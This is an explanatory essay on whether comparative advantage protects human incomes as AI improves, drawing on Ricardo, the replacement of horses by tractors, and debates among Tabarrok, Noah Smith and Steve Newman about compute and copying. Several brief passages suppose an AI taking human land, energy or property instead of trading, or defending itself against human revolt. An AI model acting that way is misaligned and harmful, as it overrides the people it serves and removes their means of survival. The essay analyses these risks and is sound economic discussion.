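# Comparative advantage and the value of trading with humans as AI improves

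## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it leaves open

Comparative advantage is the ability to make a good at a lower opportunity cost than someone else can. Opportunity cost is what a producer gives up by not putting time or a resource to its best alternative use. Economists use these ideas to explain why people, firms and countries can gain from trade even when one side is better at making everything.

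The theorem of comparative advantage implies that AI systems would still find it worthwhile to buy some things from people, even if they did every job better. It does not imply that people would earn a living from those sales, although people who bring it up in debates about AI usually do so as reassurance that they would. The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines as technology able to substitute for human workers in all labor tasks, and for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at practically every task.

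### Cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), imagined England and Portugal trading cloth for wine. Making the cloth took the labor of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal. Making the wine took 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal had an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it could make more of either with the same labor. Ricardo still concluded that Portugal would benefit from buying its cloth from England.

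Opportunity costs show why. To make its own wine, England uses 120 men who could have made 1.2 lots of cloth, while Portugal gives up only about 0.89 of a lot of cloth for the same wine. Portugal therefore has the lower opportunity cost in wine, and England has the lower one in cloth. If they swap one lot of cloth for one lot of wine, England gets its wine with the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth with the work of 80 instead of 90. The two countries need 390 men to supply themselves with both goods without trade, but only 360 with it. The labor of the 30 men this frees is the gains from trade, which are what both parties together have beyond what each could produce alone.

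Historians of economics disagree about what Ricardo wanted these figures to show. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that generations of economists have misread them as the labor in a single unit, when they count the men needed for the particular quantities traded. He says their only purpose was to show that labor does not fix the rate of exchange between goods from different countries. He also denies that Portugal was the more productive country. If he is right, it is doubtful that the textbook theorem comes from Ricardo's example, but the theorem still holds.

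Ricardo also made the point with two individuals, in a footnote. Both men can make shoes and hats, but one is better at both, by 20 percent in hats and 33 percent in shoes. Both are better off if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. This is true however large the two percentages are, as long as they differ. If they were 20,000 and 33,000, the better man should still make only shoes, which is why people use the argument when they think about AI.

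### Reports and repairs

Suppose a person can write one report or make two repairs in an hour, and an AI can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs. The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But the person gives up only half a report to make a repair, while the AI gives up two, because it could write 100 reports in the hour it takes to make 50 repairs. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs, and trading at any rate between 0.5 and 2 reports per repair leaves both better off than without trade. Below 0.5, the person would do better to write reports, and above 2, the AI would do better to make its own repairs.

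If one repair trades for one report, the person spends the hour on two repairs and receives two reports, double what they could have written in that time. The AI would have needed 144 seconds for those repairs. It instead spends 72 seconds writing the two reports it trades for them, saving 72 seconds. Other exchange rates within the range split the gain differently, and comparative advantage does not determine the split, as an Econlib essay noted in May 2026. The person earns 1.2 reports an hour at a rate of 0.6 reports per repair, and 3.8 at a rate of 1.9.

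If the AI becomes 200 times better at both tasks, it still gives up two reports for every repair, so the price range stays the same.

| | AI makes 100 reports or 50 repairs an hour | AI makes 20,000 reports or 10,000 repairs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that benefit both (reports per repair) | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Person's income from an hour of repairs | 1 to 4 reports | 1 to 4 reports |
| AI time that the person's hour replaces | 144 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
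| AI time saved after payment, at one report per repair | 72 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

An hour of human repairs used to replace 4 percent of an AI hour and now replaces 0.02 percent. At this price, the AI gains two reports in both columns, but that is 2 percent of what the slower AI can write in an hour and 0.01 percent of what the faster one can. In this sense, the value of trading with humans shrinks as AI improves. The gain never reaches zero, but as the AI gets faster, less of its time spent on trading is enough to cancel the gain.

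Trade does have such transaction costs, which come from finding a partner, explaining the task, checking the work and enforcing the deal. For many jobs, as *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. Suppose explaining and checking an hour of repairs takes ten seconds of AI time. The slower AI still comes out 62 seconds ahead. The faster one loses more than nine seconds on the deal, and no price the person would accept would make it worthwhile. If the overhead also falls 200-fold, to 0.05 seconds, the trade is worthwhile again. Much therefore depends on whether transaction costs fall as fast as the AI's own production time.

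Real progress is also unlikely to multiply every skill by the same number. If the AI had improved only at repairs, from 50 an hour to 200, a repair would take it half as long as a report, just as it does for the person, and the gains from trade would vanish. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, gave a similar example for the United States and China. An American worker makes 2 units of one good or 0.5 of another, and a Chinese worker makes 0.05 of the first or 0.2 of the second. Free trade doubles American real income per head from 0.5 to 1.0 on his index. Then Chinese productivity rises sixteenfold in the good that America exports. The two countries' opportunity costs become equal, trade stops, and American income falls back to 0.5, even though American workers are as productive as before.

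Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2013) simulated Chinese growth in a model with many countries and found that, contrary to Samuelson's conjecture, the large majority gain more when China catches up fastest in its relatively weak sectors. Calculations with only two parties can mislead when there are many parties to trade with, but they are arguably a better guide if nearly all human trade comes to be with AI systems.

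### What the theorem takes for granted

In the example of trade between England and Portugal, both countries survive whether or not they trade, and each has a fixed number of workers. Either can refuse a bad offer, shipping is free, and neither takes over the other's vineyards or looms. Economists seldom need to examine these assumptions for two countries, but all of them are in doubt for trade between humans and AIs.

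Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, observe that the standard theory of competitive markets rules out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. If so, they would also survive with trade, because an opportunity to trade takes nothing away from them. Coles and Hammond think this assumption is plainly false of almost every economy, because few individuals could last long on their own.

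The assumption that the stock of labor is fixed is also doubtful. Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool that divides tasks between ten humans and ten AIs. The humans still get work even when the AIs are far better at everything. Simon Lermen, in *Comparative advantage and AI*, objects that the number of AIs need not stay at ten, though he notes that Krier does not believe comparative advantage alone will make AI development go well. The theorem still holds if AIs are cheap to copy, but AI labor is then limited by compute, the computing power it runs on, rather than by hours as human labor is. If owners can add AI workers at will, they no longer give up two reports when an AI does a repair. They need only a small amount of chips, land and electricity, and a human has to be worth hiring at that price.

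In the LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Sherrinford notes that "better off" in Ricardo's model means better off than alone, so both parties must be free to refuse to trade. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal might order its people to make wine. An efficient dictator would allocate work between the two countries by comparative advantage, just as free merchants would, but whether the Portuguese ended up better off would depend on the dictator's wishes. Horses were in a similar position because they could never opt out of dealing with their owners.

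A reader of the same essay disputed the idea that exchange is free by asking at what price one should let a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. After accounting for supervision and spoiled food, the toddler might have to pay to be allowed to cook. This is a stronger claim than the one about ten seconds of explaining, because it implies that human help could have negative value even if it were free.

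Workers also need land and tools, and Ricardo acknowledged part of this condition. In his example, England sells cloth because English capital stays in England, where its owners prefer a lower profit to the risk of trusting a foreign government. He wrote that if capital and labor could move freely, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. An investor choosing between equipping a human workshop and building a data center has much less reason to accept a lower profit, so workers who depend on other people's tools cannot count on keeping them.

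### The floor under a person's income

Self-sufficiency income is what a person could produce without trading, with the land and tools they still control. As long as they keep these, voluntary trade cannot leave them with less than this income, however productive the other side becomes. An AI on the neighboring plot changes the prices at which the person can buy and sell, but not what the person's own plot yields. The person can always live off that plot without trading, and will only accept trades that improve on that. This is why American income in Samuelson's example fell to 0.5 but no further.

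Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do at least as well by trading as by being self-sufficient, but that floor may be very low. Someone with a rented flat and a laptop has a self-sufficiency income close to zero, so their wages could fall well below what they need to buy enough food without contradicting Ricardo.

The floor can also disappear when others bid for the land or energy on which the person depends. In the reports and repairs example, suppose the person's tools use one unit of electricity an hour for either task, and the same unit would run the AI long enough to write ten reports. The AI will then pay up to ten reports for it. A person who has to buy electricity cannot match that bid, because an hour of repairs earns four reports at most. Without electricity, the person can neither do repairs to trade nor write reports at home. A person who owns the electricity, say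 from a rooftop panel, can sell it for nearly ten reports and ends up richer. If the AI becomes 200 times as productive on the same power, its top bid rises to 2,000 reports, which makes the owner richer still and the buyer even less able to compete.

Coles and Hammond show how far this can go in a market that works perfectly. In their model, farmers grow a single crop using labor and land in fixed proportions and differ only in how much land they own. When labor is plentiful and land is scarce, rents rise and wages fall. In the extreme case, the wage is zero, rent equals the whole value of the crop, and only people with enough land to feed themselves survive.

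Suppose there are 100 people and 200 acres, each acre feeds one person, and one worker can farm ten acres. Twenty-five people own eight acres each, and the other 75 own nothing. The owners can farm all the land themselves, so labor has no market value, and 75 people starve even though the harvest could feed the whole population twice over. Coles and Hammond prove that such an outcome is still Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could help anyone without hurting someone else.

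Their remedies work by changing who receives the land or the rent. With the numbers above, taxing rents at 50% and dividing the revenue equally would keep all 100 people alive. A food subsidy would save nobody because the taxes that fund it would cancel it out, though that result depends on the fixed proportions of labor and land. The model doesn't include AI. Adding AI workers would push it toward the extreme case by making labor more plentiful relative to land, while better AI farming methods would push it the other way by raising the yield of each acre.

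### Three questions

The theorem therefore has to be supplemented with facts about particular cases. Three questions bring out the facts that matter.

1. *Are there gains from trade?* There are none if transaction costs exceed the saving, or if humans make nothing that the AI wants. Lermen notes that Krier's tool assigns humans to crafts, furniture and therapy for other humans, for which an AI may have no use at all.

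2. *Does the human share cover subsistence cost?* Subsistence cost is the price of the food, energy, land and shelter that keep a person alive. The person in the example earns between one and four reports an hour at either AI speed. Whether that is a living depends on how many reports a day's food costs, and so on what others will pay for farmland and power.

3. *Does the AI gain more by trading than by taking?* Ricardo compared trade with isolation and had no reason to compare it with conquest. The faster AI in the example gains at most 0.54 seconds of its own time from an hour of human repairs, and the land and electricity that support the human might run it for much longer than that. Against this it would have to set the cost of a fight and the loss of future trade, neither of which appears in the figures for cloth and wine.

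## How engines replaced horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labor became worth less than their upkeep even though they still had a comparative advantage at something. Economists have used the example since at least the early 1980s to ask whether the same could happen to people.

### From 26.7 million to three million

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful, despite predictions that horses would disappear. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a May 2025 essay, describes how this happened in England. Competition from the railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in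 early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses had to carry all the extra goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Predictions that engines would replace horses came true with the internal combustion engine. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than three million, a fall of almost 90 percent.

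Engines replaced horses in cities before they replaced them on farms. The number of horses living off farms dropped from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, when only 7 percent of farms had a tractor. On farms, tractors took over the heavy pulling first. Early tractors could plow but not cultivate between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, a general-purpose tractor introduced in 1924, could do both, and the rubber tires of the 1930s made tractors good at hauling too. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that by 1956 farmers used their animals mainly to pull light implements such as planters. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

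| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The decline sped up. Numbers fell by about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940, 6 percent in the 1940s, and 10 percent from 1950 to 1958.

### Why comparative advantage did not help

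*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, and a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles to plow an acre and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plow should have the horse plow one of them. This frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, so the horse's day of work is worth what that extra hauling earns.

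Suppose haulage pays 12 cents per ton-mile, and a horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day costs a dollar a day to keep. The horse earns $1.20 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If competition from trucks and other tractors pushes the rate down to 8 cents, the horse earns only 80 cents and the farmer loses 20 cents a day. The horse still has a comparative advantage in plowing, because neither its abilities nor the machine's have changed.

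Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But feed was only part of the cost. If half of the dollar in the example pays for stabling and the farmer's time, the horse loses money even with free hay once the rate drops below 5 cents. Looking after horses took a lot of labor. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 the tractor was saving farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields and another 760 million in animal care.

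Replacement by machines may do less to lower the cost of supporting people than it did for horses. Tractors do not need hay, so the land that fed horses became less scarce as horses disappeared. By 1960 farmers had switched most of it to growing food and fiber for people. AI systems would compete with people for land and electricity, even as they made other goods cheaper.

### Why the numbers fell

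The horse population collapsed because breeders stopped replacing their animals, so few horses had to die early, at least at first. Olmstead and Rhode explain this with the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When the ratio is below one, a breeder loses money on each colt. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by 7 to 9 percent.

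The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. By then, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered studs as a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Many older horses kept working because their owners had already paid to raise them, so a horse was worth keeping if its work covered its daily upkeep, even when raising a replacement would not have been worthwhile.

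By the mid-1920s, horses still supplied more than half of the power in use on farms, but in most years they accounted for only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power. The number of horses was therefore a poor guide to their prospects. If the parallel holds for people, trouble would appear first in what firms invest in and later in employment figures.

### How economists have used the analogy

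The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1982 that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over physical work. He doubted that human labor would remain the main factor of production (reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared this with how tractors had replaced horses in farming. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions (reprinted by Fabius Maximus, 2015).

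Leontief's prediction has not yet come true. American unemployment topped 10 percent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. He may have been wrong about people or only early. The history of horses is not enough to tell which, because horses also benefited from new technology for decades before engines replaced them.

In 2015, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful tasks even in a highly automated economy. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) parodied the claim by putting horses in place of workers. Horses still had useful tasks, but an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. The post raised the question of what would happen to people without property if the same became true of them.

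Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Leontief was right that human labor could lose its importance but wrong to treat people as if they were horses, because people want the company of other people, can own capital, and can vote or revolt. They also expected human dexterity and common sense to stay ahead of machines for at least another decade, though this would only postpone the problem.

### Tabarrok's two replies

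Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argued that even an AI able to do every human task would leave human labor with some value. He pointed out that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800. He gives four reasons:

- Cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend on things that workers still make.
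- Automation attracts investment, so each worker has more equipment.
- New machines often replace old machines and not workers.
- Automation creates new tasks, such as building and maintaining the machines.

He gives the tractor's replacement of the horse-drawn plow as an example of one machine replacing another, and says it displaced no labor. That is hard to reconcile with Olmstead and Rhode's estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the work of 1.7 million people, equal to 24 percent of farm employment. Many workers could find jobs elsewhere, so this does not refute his broader point. But the example also shows that the labor share could stay level while horses lost nearly all their work, because economists count horses as capital.

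The obvious objection is that AGI would be general, while earlier machines did particular jobs. Tabarrok answered that workers of below-average ability have already faced general competition. Population growth, cities and better communications put them in the same labor market as tens or hundreds of millions of more able people, and their incomes rose. He attributed the rise to comparative advantage.

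Many readers responded by asking about the horses. Others, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, accepted that labor would be worth something but said it could be worth less than the cost of subsistence. Tabarrok replied to both objections in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He now attributed rising wages mainly to technology and capital growing faster than the supply of labor, rather than to comparative advantage. He also gave three reasons why engines completely replaced horses but AI probably will not completely replace people.

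Tabarrok says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people, meaning that there is no constant exchange rate between AI and human labor across tasks. If an AI that does the work of ten software engineers were a perfect substitute, it would also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one group for the other when relative wages change, is just under 2, while for perfect substitutes it is infinite.

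When AI is better at some tasks than at others, an extra person can free AI systems to specialize, so people produce more as AI becomes more plentiful. Tabarrok admits that people's wages could still fall if the price of what they make drops faster than their output rises. He thinks engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had no such gain in output to offset falling prices for food and transport.

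The farm record does not fit Tabarrok's argument well. Tractors' abilities were uneven for decades, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. Horses lasted partly because tractors were imperfect substitutes, but manufacturers kept fixing their shortcomings. Tabarrok's argument therefore depends on AI's abilities staying uneven, which is a stronger claim than that they are uneven now.

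Unlike horses, people can use better tools, such as tractors. Tabarrok expects AI to produce inventions that make workers more productive and to attract investment that gives them more equipment. He notes that farmers still make money even though food is cheap, because each farmer now grows much more of it.

Horses benefited from technology before 1900. For example, a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart. But later investment went into equipment for tractors instead. According to a comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, towns also rebuilt their roads for cars, which probably made horses less productive. Similarly, a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues may get less done if nearly all the colleagues are AIs.

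The essay's author sketches a model of this problem in the comments. Output comes from people with equipment and from fully automated production:

Output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

L is human labor, K_h is the equipment people use and K_r is the automated equipment. A_h and A_r are the productivity of human and automated production, and α is labor's share of the output that people produce, usually about two-thirds. Investors move capital to whichever method pays more, so people get less equipment if A_r rises faster than A_h. The wage falls unless A_h grows at least 1−α times as fast as A_r, or about a third as fast. If automated production improves by 10 percent a year and human production by 2 percent, the wage falls by about 2 percent a year. If human production improves by 4 percent instead, the wage rises. Tabarrok could therefore be right in this model, but not just because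 people can use tools.

People own the AI systems and will spend the proceeds. Tabarrok expects much of the money to go to whatever is least automated, because automated services become nearly free. Google, for example, made research far more productive, but people spent little of the gain on Google and more on restaurants and healthcare. When engines replaced horses, by contrast, people spent the income from mechanized farming and transport mostly on things that horses could not provide.

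Tabarrok says his argument could fail in two ways, though he thinks both are unlikely. Robots with roughly human intelligence could take many jobs without adding much to growth, or people could spend most of their income on virtual-world status goods that only AI can make.

Tabarrok's critics were more worried about AI that keeps improving. Like Lermen, they argued that owners could run more AI systems instead of hiring people to free up existing ones. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a 10-watt AI could outdo the best people at everything, the energy that keeps one person alive would run ten such systems. Farmers made the same calculation about horses, and differences in relative skill would not change it. His defenders doubt that AI will become so general and so cheap, and point out that top chess players still have jobs although computers play far better. But people pay to watch chess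 players because they are human, so the example is weak evidence about other work.

### What people have that horses lacked

*Learning new tasks* protects wages whether or not anyone respects the law. Horses also moved into new work when railways took over their old work, but they could do far fewer things than people can. Tabarrok imagines people running research laboratories or companies staffed by AI. These roles would protect wages as long as people were worth what they cost to employ, but an AI that can learn any human task could learn these roles too.

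*Consuming* helps wages if people want to buy from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to last, and give coaches, therapists and teachers as examples. Unlimited wants are not enough, since even infinite demand for transport would have done little for horses. Some people still want horses for their own sake. The United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, and almost all were for recreation. Demand for human company may be much stronger, but customers need money to pay for it. If most wages have collapsed, their money has to come from property or government payments, so even a therapist's wage would depend on the law protecting clients' income.

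Employers do not breed workers, so a fall in wages would not stop people from being born in the way that a fall in horse prices stopped breeding. This difference protects neither wages nor other income. It might even make wages lower, because the supply of workers would not shrink to match demand. People who could not earn enough to live on would then depend on others' willingness to support them. Many farmers kept old horses out of attachment, and in 1940 meat plants under federal inspection slaughtered only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956 they slaughtered 49 percent, mostly for dog and cat food.

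In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) offer children as a happier precedent than horses. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work and sent them to school instead. But those children had parents who loved them and still earned an income.

*Owning property and capital* protects non-wage income but does nothing for wages. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still make most people much richer. They compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, who make up 6 percent of the workforce and live well off an economy where migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They are not neutral, since they want full automation as soon as possible, but their arithmetic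 does not depend on that.

The weak point is that wealth is unevenly distributed. People who own shares in AI companies would benefit as a farmer does from buying a tractor, but people with only their labor to sell would be closer to the horse's position. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 percent of total wealth. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who have only their wages might even starve, though they think the risk is small in rich democracies.

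Even owners can lose if they own the wrong things. The real value of farmers' horses halved in a decade, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the tractor left the country with at least 956,000 fewer farms by 1960. Ownership also helps only while courts can enforce it and AI systems do not take the property.

*Voting* could protect both wages and other income, again only while governments can enforce the law. Voters could restrict automation in some jobs or share out its proceeds. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Barnett and colleagues are optimistic because social spending in rich countries has grown from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. This is decent evidence that rich democracies share their wealth, but weaker evidence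 about how a government would treat citizens whose labor it no longer needed, because workers were producing most of that wealth at the time.

The last difference on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list is that people, unlike horses, can revolt. A revolt could win people an income even if the law had failed them, but only if they could threaten whoever controls the wealth. A general strike is a weak threat if nobody needs the workers, and violence is unlikely to succeed against a superintelligence that can defend itself. A paper discussed at the Hoover Institution uses the collapse of the horse population to argue that neither trade nor competition between superintelligences is likely to protect people in that situation.

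## Noah Smith's argument from scarce computing power

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, pointed out in March 2024 that the world has a limited amount of compute. That limit is a reason to doubt the later assumption by Tabarrok's critics that owners could keep adding AI systems.

### The doctor and the engineer

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every task. He still thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

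Smith begins with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. This works because there is only one of him. Smith calls such a limit a producer-specific constraint, because it restricts one producer and not the other. For AI, he thinks the constraint is compute, which human brains and muscles don't use. Once AI can do practically anything, using compute for one task means giving up another task it could have been used for, so every use has an opportunity cost.

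Smith illustrates this with a doctor. Suppose a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000. The human doctor has nothing nearly as valuable to do with her hour, so she should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

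Smith expects such work to pay well because AI would make its customers rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year in 2024 dollars, he says, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Whether a hairdresser could live well on $300 haircuts would depend on how much the same customers bid for housing and energy.

Many technologists told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He answered that his argument would hold however abundant compute was, because more AI makes society richer, richer people spend more on whatever AI does best, and so it costs more to divert AI to anything else. He is right that AI's opportunity cost never falls to zero, but that cost keeps rising only if demand for compute grows faster than owners can add to the supply.

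Smith also recommends a formal model, Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which is gloomier than his essay. By his account, human labor in the model remains a valuable complement to machines until machines take over the last task. Wages then suddenly collapse, though not to zero. Wages keep rising without limit only if there are always a few tasks that only people can do.

### What Smith clarified in 2026

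When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs for everyone no matter how good AI became. He had claimed only that this was possible if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. His examples were a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. He wrote that the economic danger is really that AI will use up the land and energy people need, not that it will take all the jobs. He now presents the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

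The 2024 essay already included this condition, in its discussion of horses. Smith thinks horses declined mainly because city land for stables and people's time were scarce. He thinks scarce energy could do the same to humans, if the owners of AI bid its price so high that other people cannot afford fuel or food. He notes that markets have diverted resources from local people before. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short.

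Smith's emphasis has changed more than his argument. In 2024 he expected governments to step in if AI threatened people's energy supply, but he doubted that they would need to, because turning energy into chips is so difficult. His evidence was Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices had changed little, so he concluded that bottlenecks specific to compute were driving the cost up. Rock's Law is weak evidence that compute will stay scarce, because a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power.

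The essay also assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits. Smith lists the end of human ownership among his worries, along with inequality and the difficulty of retraining. Losing ownership would undermine his account of wages in particular, because the $300 haircut depends on a rich human customer.

### Why copying matters

The software engineer Steve Newman replied to Smith within days, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He raised transaction costs, and also objected that most jobs use valuable inputs other than labor. Nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and a delivery firm would not trust a van to a human driver if AI drove more safely. Smith's example leaves out these inputs. Suppose the doctor needs a consulting room, and other firms would pay $250 an hour for the space. Her appointment is worth $200, so a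 clinic would lose money on it even if she worked for free.

Newman also noticed that Smith's argument changes when it reaches energy. Until then, economics is supposed to keep people in work, but afterwards the argument depends on a political prediction that governments won't let people starve.

The two men then corresponded by email. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why an owner who cared only about growth would not put everything into "fabs fabs fabs", meaning chip factories. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. Newman accepted that compute is limited at any given moment, but argued that over a longer period, keeping human workers means giving up chip factories that the same resources could have built.

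Smith did not dispute the logic. He compared it to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, which is close to what Coles and Hammond proved. He said it depends on technology whether owners could keep turning resources into compute. If they could, governments could protect human jobs with a single rule limiting the energy data centers use, or they could nationalize natural resources and share the proceeds through something like Alaska's oil fund.

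By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the argument. People should have plenty of work if a natural or legal limit stops owners from efficiently creating ever more AI. Sharing out wealth would make jobs unnecessary. Without such a limit or shared wealth, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit, while Smith left the question open.

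Newman's doubt is reasonable because AI labor can be copied. Nobody can duplicate Smith's venture capitalist, and training another person to his level would take decades. A trained model is a file that runs on any suitable hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that the resources used to train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. Training may be very expensive, but afterwards owners gain by adding copies as long as another one earns more than it costs to run.

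A reply on the forum LessWrong makes the same point about an AI that wants to compute as many prime numbers as possible. It responds to the suggestion that such an AI would leave the power plants to people so it could save its own effort for primes. A person who loved primes would have to choose between the two jobs, because a person has only so many hours. But an AI has no fixed size, so if running the power plants itself gives it more computing power, it may compute more primes as well.

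The reply then gives the example of two people on a desert island with just enough food for both, where each does better with the other's help. In a second version, one of them is an alien that can split into two copies. The alien produces five units of goods a day and the human produces one. The food that keeps the human alive could instead support a second alien, which would produce five units a day rather than one. The person who had made the suggestion answered that the alien might get hurt in a fight. That may be a good reason for the alien to leave the human alone, but it has nothing to do with comparative advantage.

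### Two prices for an AI hour

Smith's figures can show how much copying matters. If we call the compute in his example an AI hour, one AI hour provides five times as much medical care as an hour of the human doctor's time. A clinic deciding whether to hire her will compare her hourly wage with what the same care would cost from AI, which is a fifth of the price of an AI hour. It will also never pay more than the $200 her care is worth.

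Suppose first that the number of AI hours is fixed, and that engineering firms would buy all of them at $2,000 each. The clinic would have to match that price, so a fifth of an AI hour would cost it $400. The clinic would be better off hiring the doctor, and could pay her up to $200.

Suppose that anyone can supply another AI hour by spending $10 on chips, power and buildings. At a price of $2,000 the supplier makes $1,990, so suppliers keep adding hours. The added hours fill the engineering jobs, then the medical ones, and suppliers stop when another hour would sell for less than $10. The clinic can then buy the care the doctor provides in an hour from AI for $2, so it will not pay her more than $2 an hour.

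The difference between the two cases grows as AI improves. Suppose AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, and engineering work keeps its value. If AI hours are fixed, firms bid $20,000 for each one. The doctor's hour now replaces only a fiftieth of an AI hour, but that fiftieth is still worth $400. If suppliers can add AI hours at $10 each, replacing the doctor's hour with AI costs 20 cents.

| | AI hours are fixed | Suppliers can add AI hours for $10 |
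|---|---|---|
| Price of an AI hour | $2,000 | $10 |
| Cost of replacing the doctor's hour with AI | $400 | $2 |
| Most the clinic would pay her | $200 | $2 |
| Price after AI improves tenfold | $20,000 | $10 |
| Cost of replacing the doctor's hour then | $400 | $0.20 |
| Most the clinic would pay her then | $200 | $0.20 |

The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine in every case. If the supply of computing power is fixed, AI can improve indefinitely without lowering her pay, but if the supply can expand, every improvement lowers her pay unless the cost of an AI hour rises just as fast. Pascual Restrepo's formal model similarly ties wages to the price of computing power.

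How much the doctor benefits also depends on why an AI hour is expensive. Suppose $9 of the $10 pays for chips and buildings, and $1 pays for electricity. If chips and buildings become ten times as expensive, an AI hour costs $91. Replacing an hour of the doctor's work with the original AI, which is five times as good as she is, then costs $18.20, so she can earn up to that much while her electricity bill stays the same. If electricity becomes ten times as expensive instead, an AI hour costs $19. She can then earn up to $3.80, less than twice as much as before, but her electricity costs ten times as much. Smith's argument therefore depends on a constraint that applies only to AI. Scarce land, like scarce electricity, would also raise people's own living costs, and Matthew Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence starts from there.

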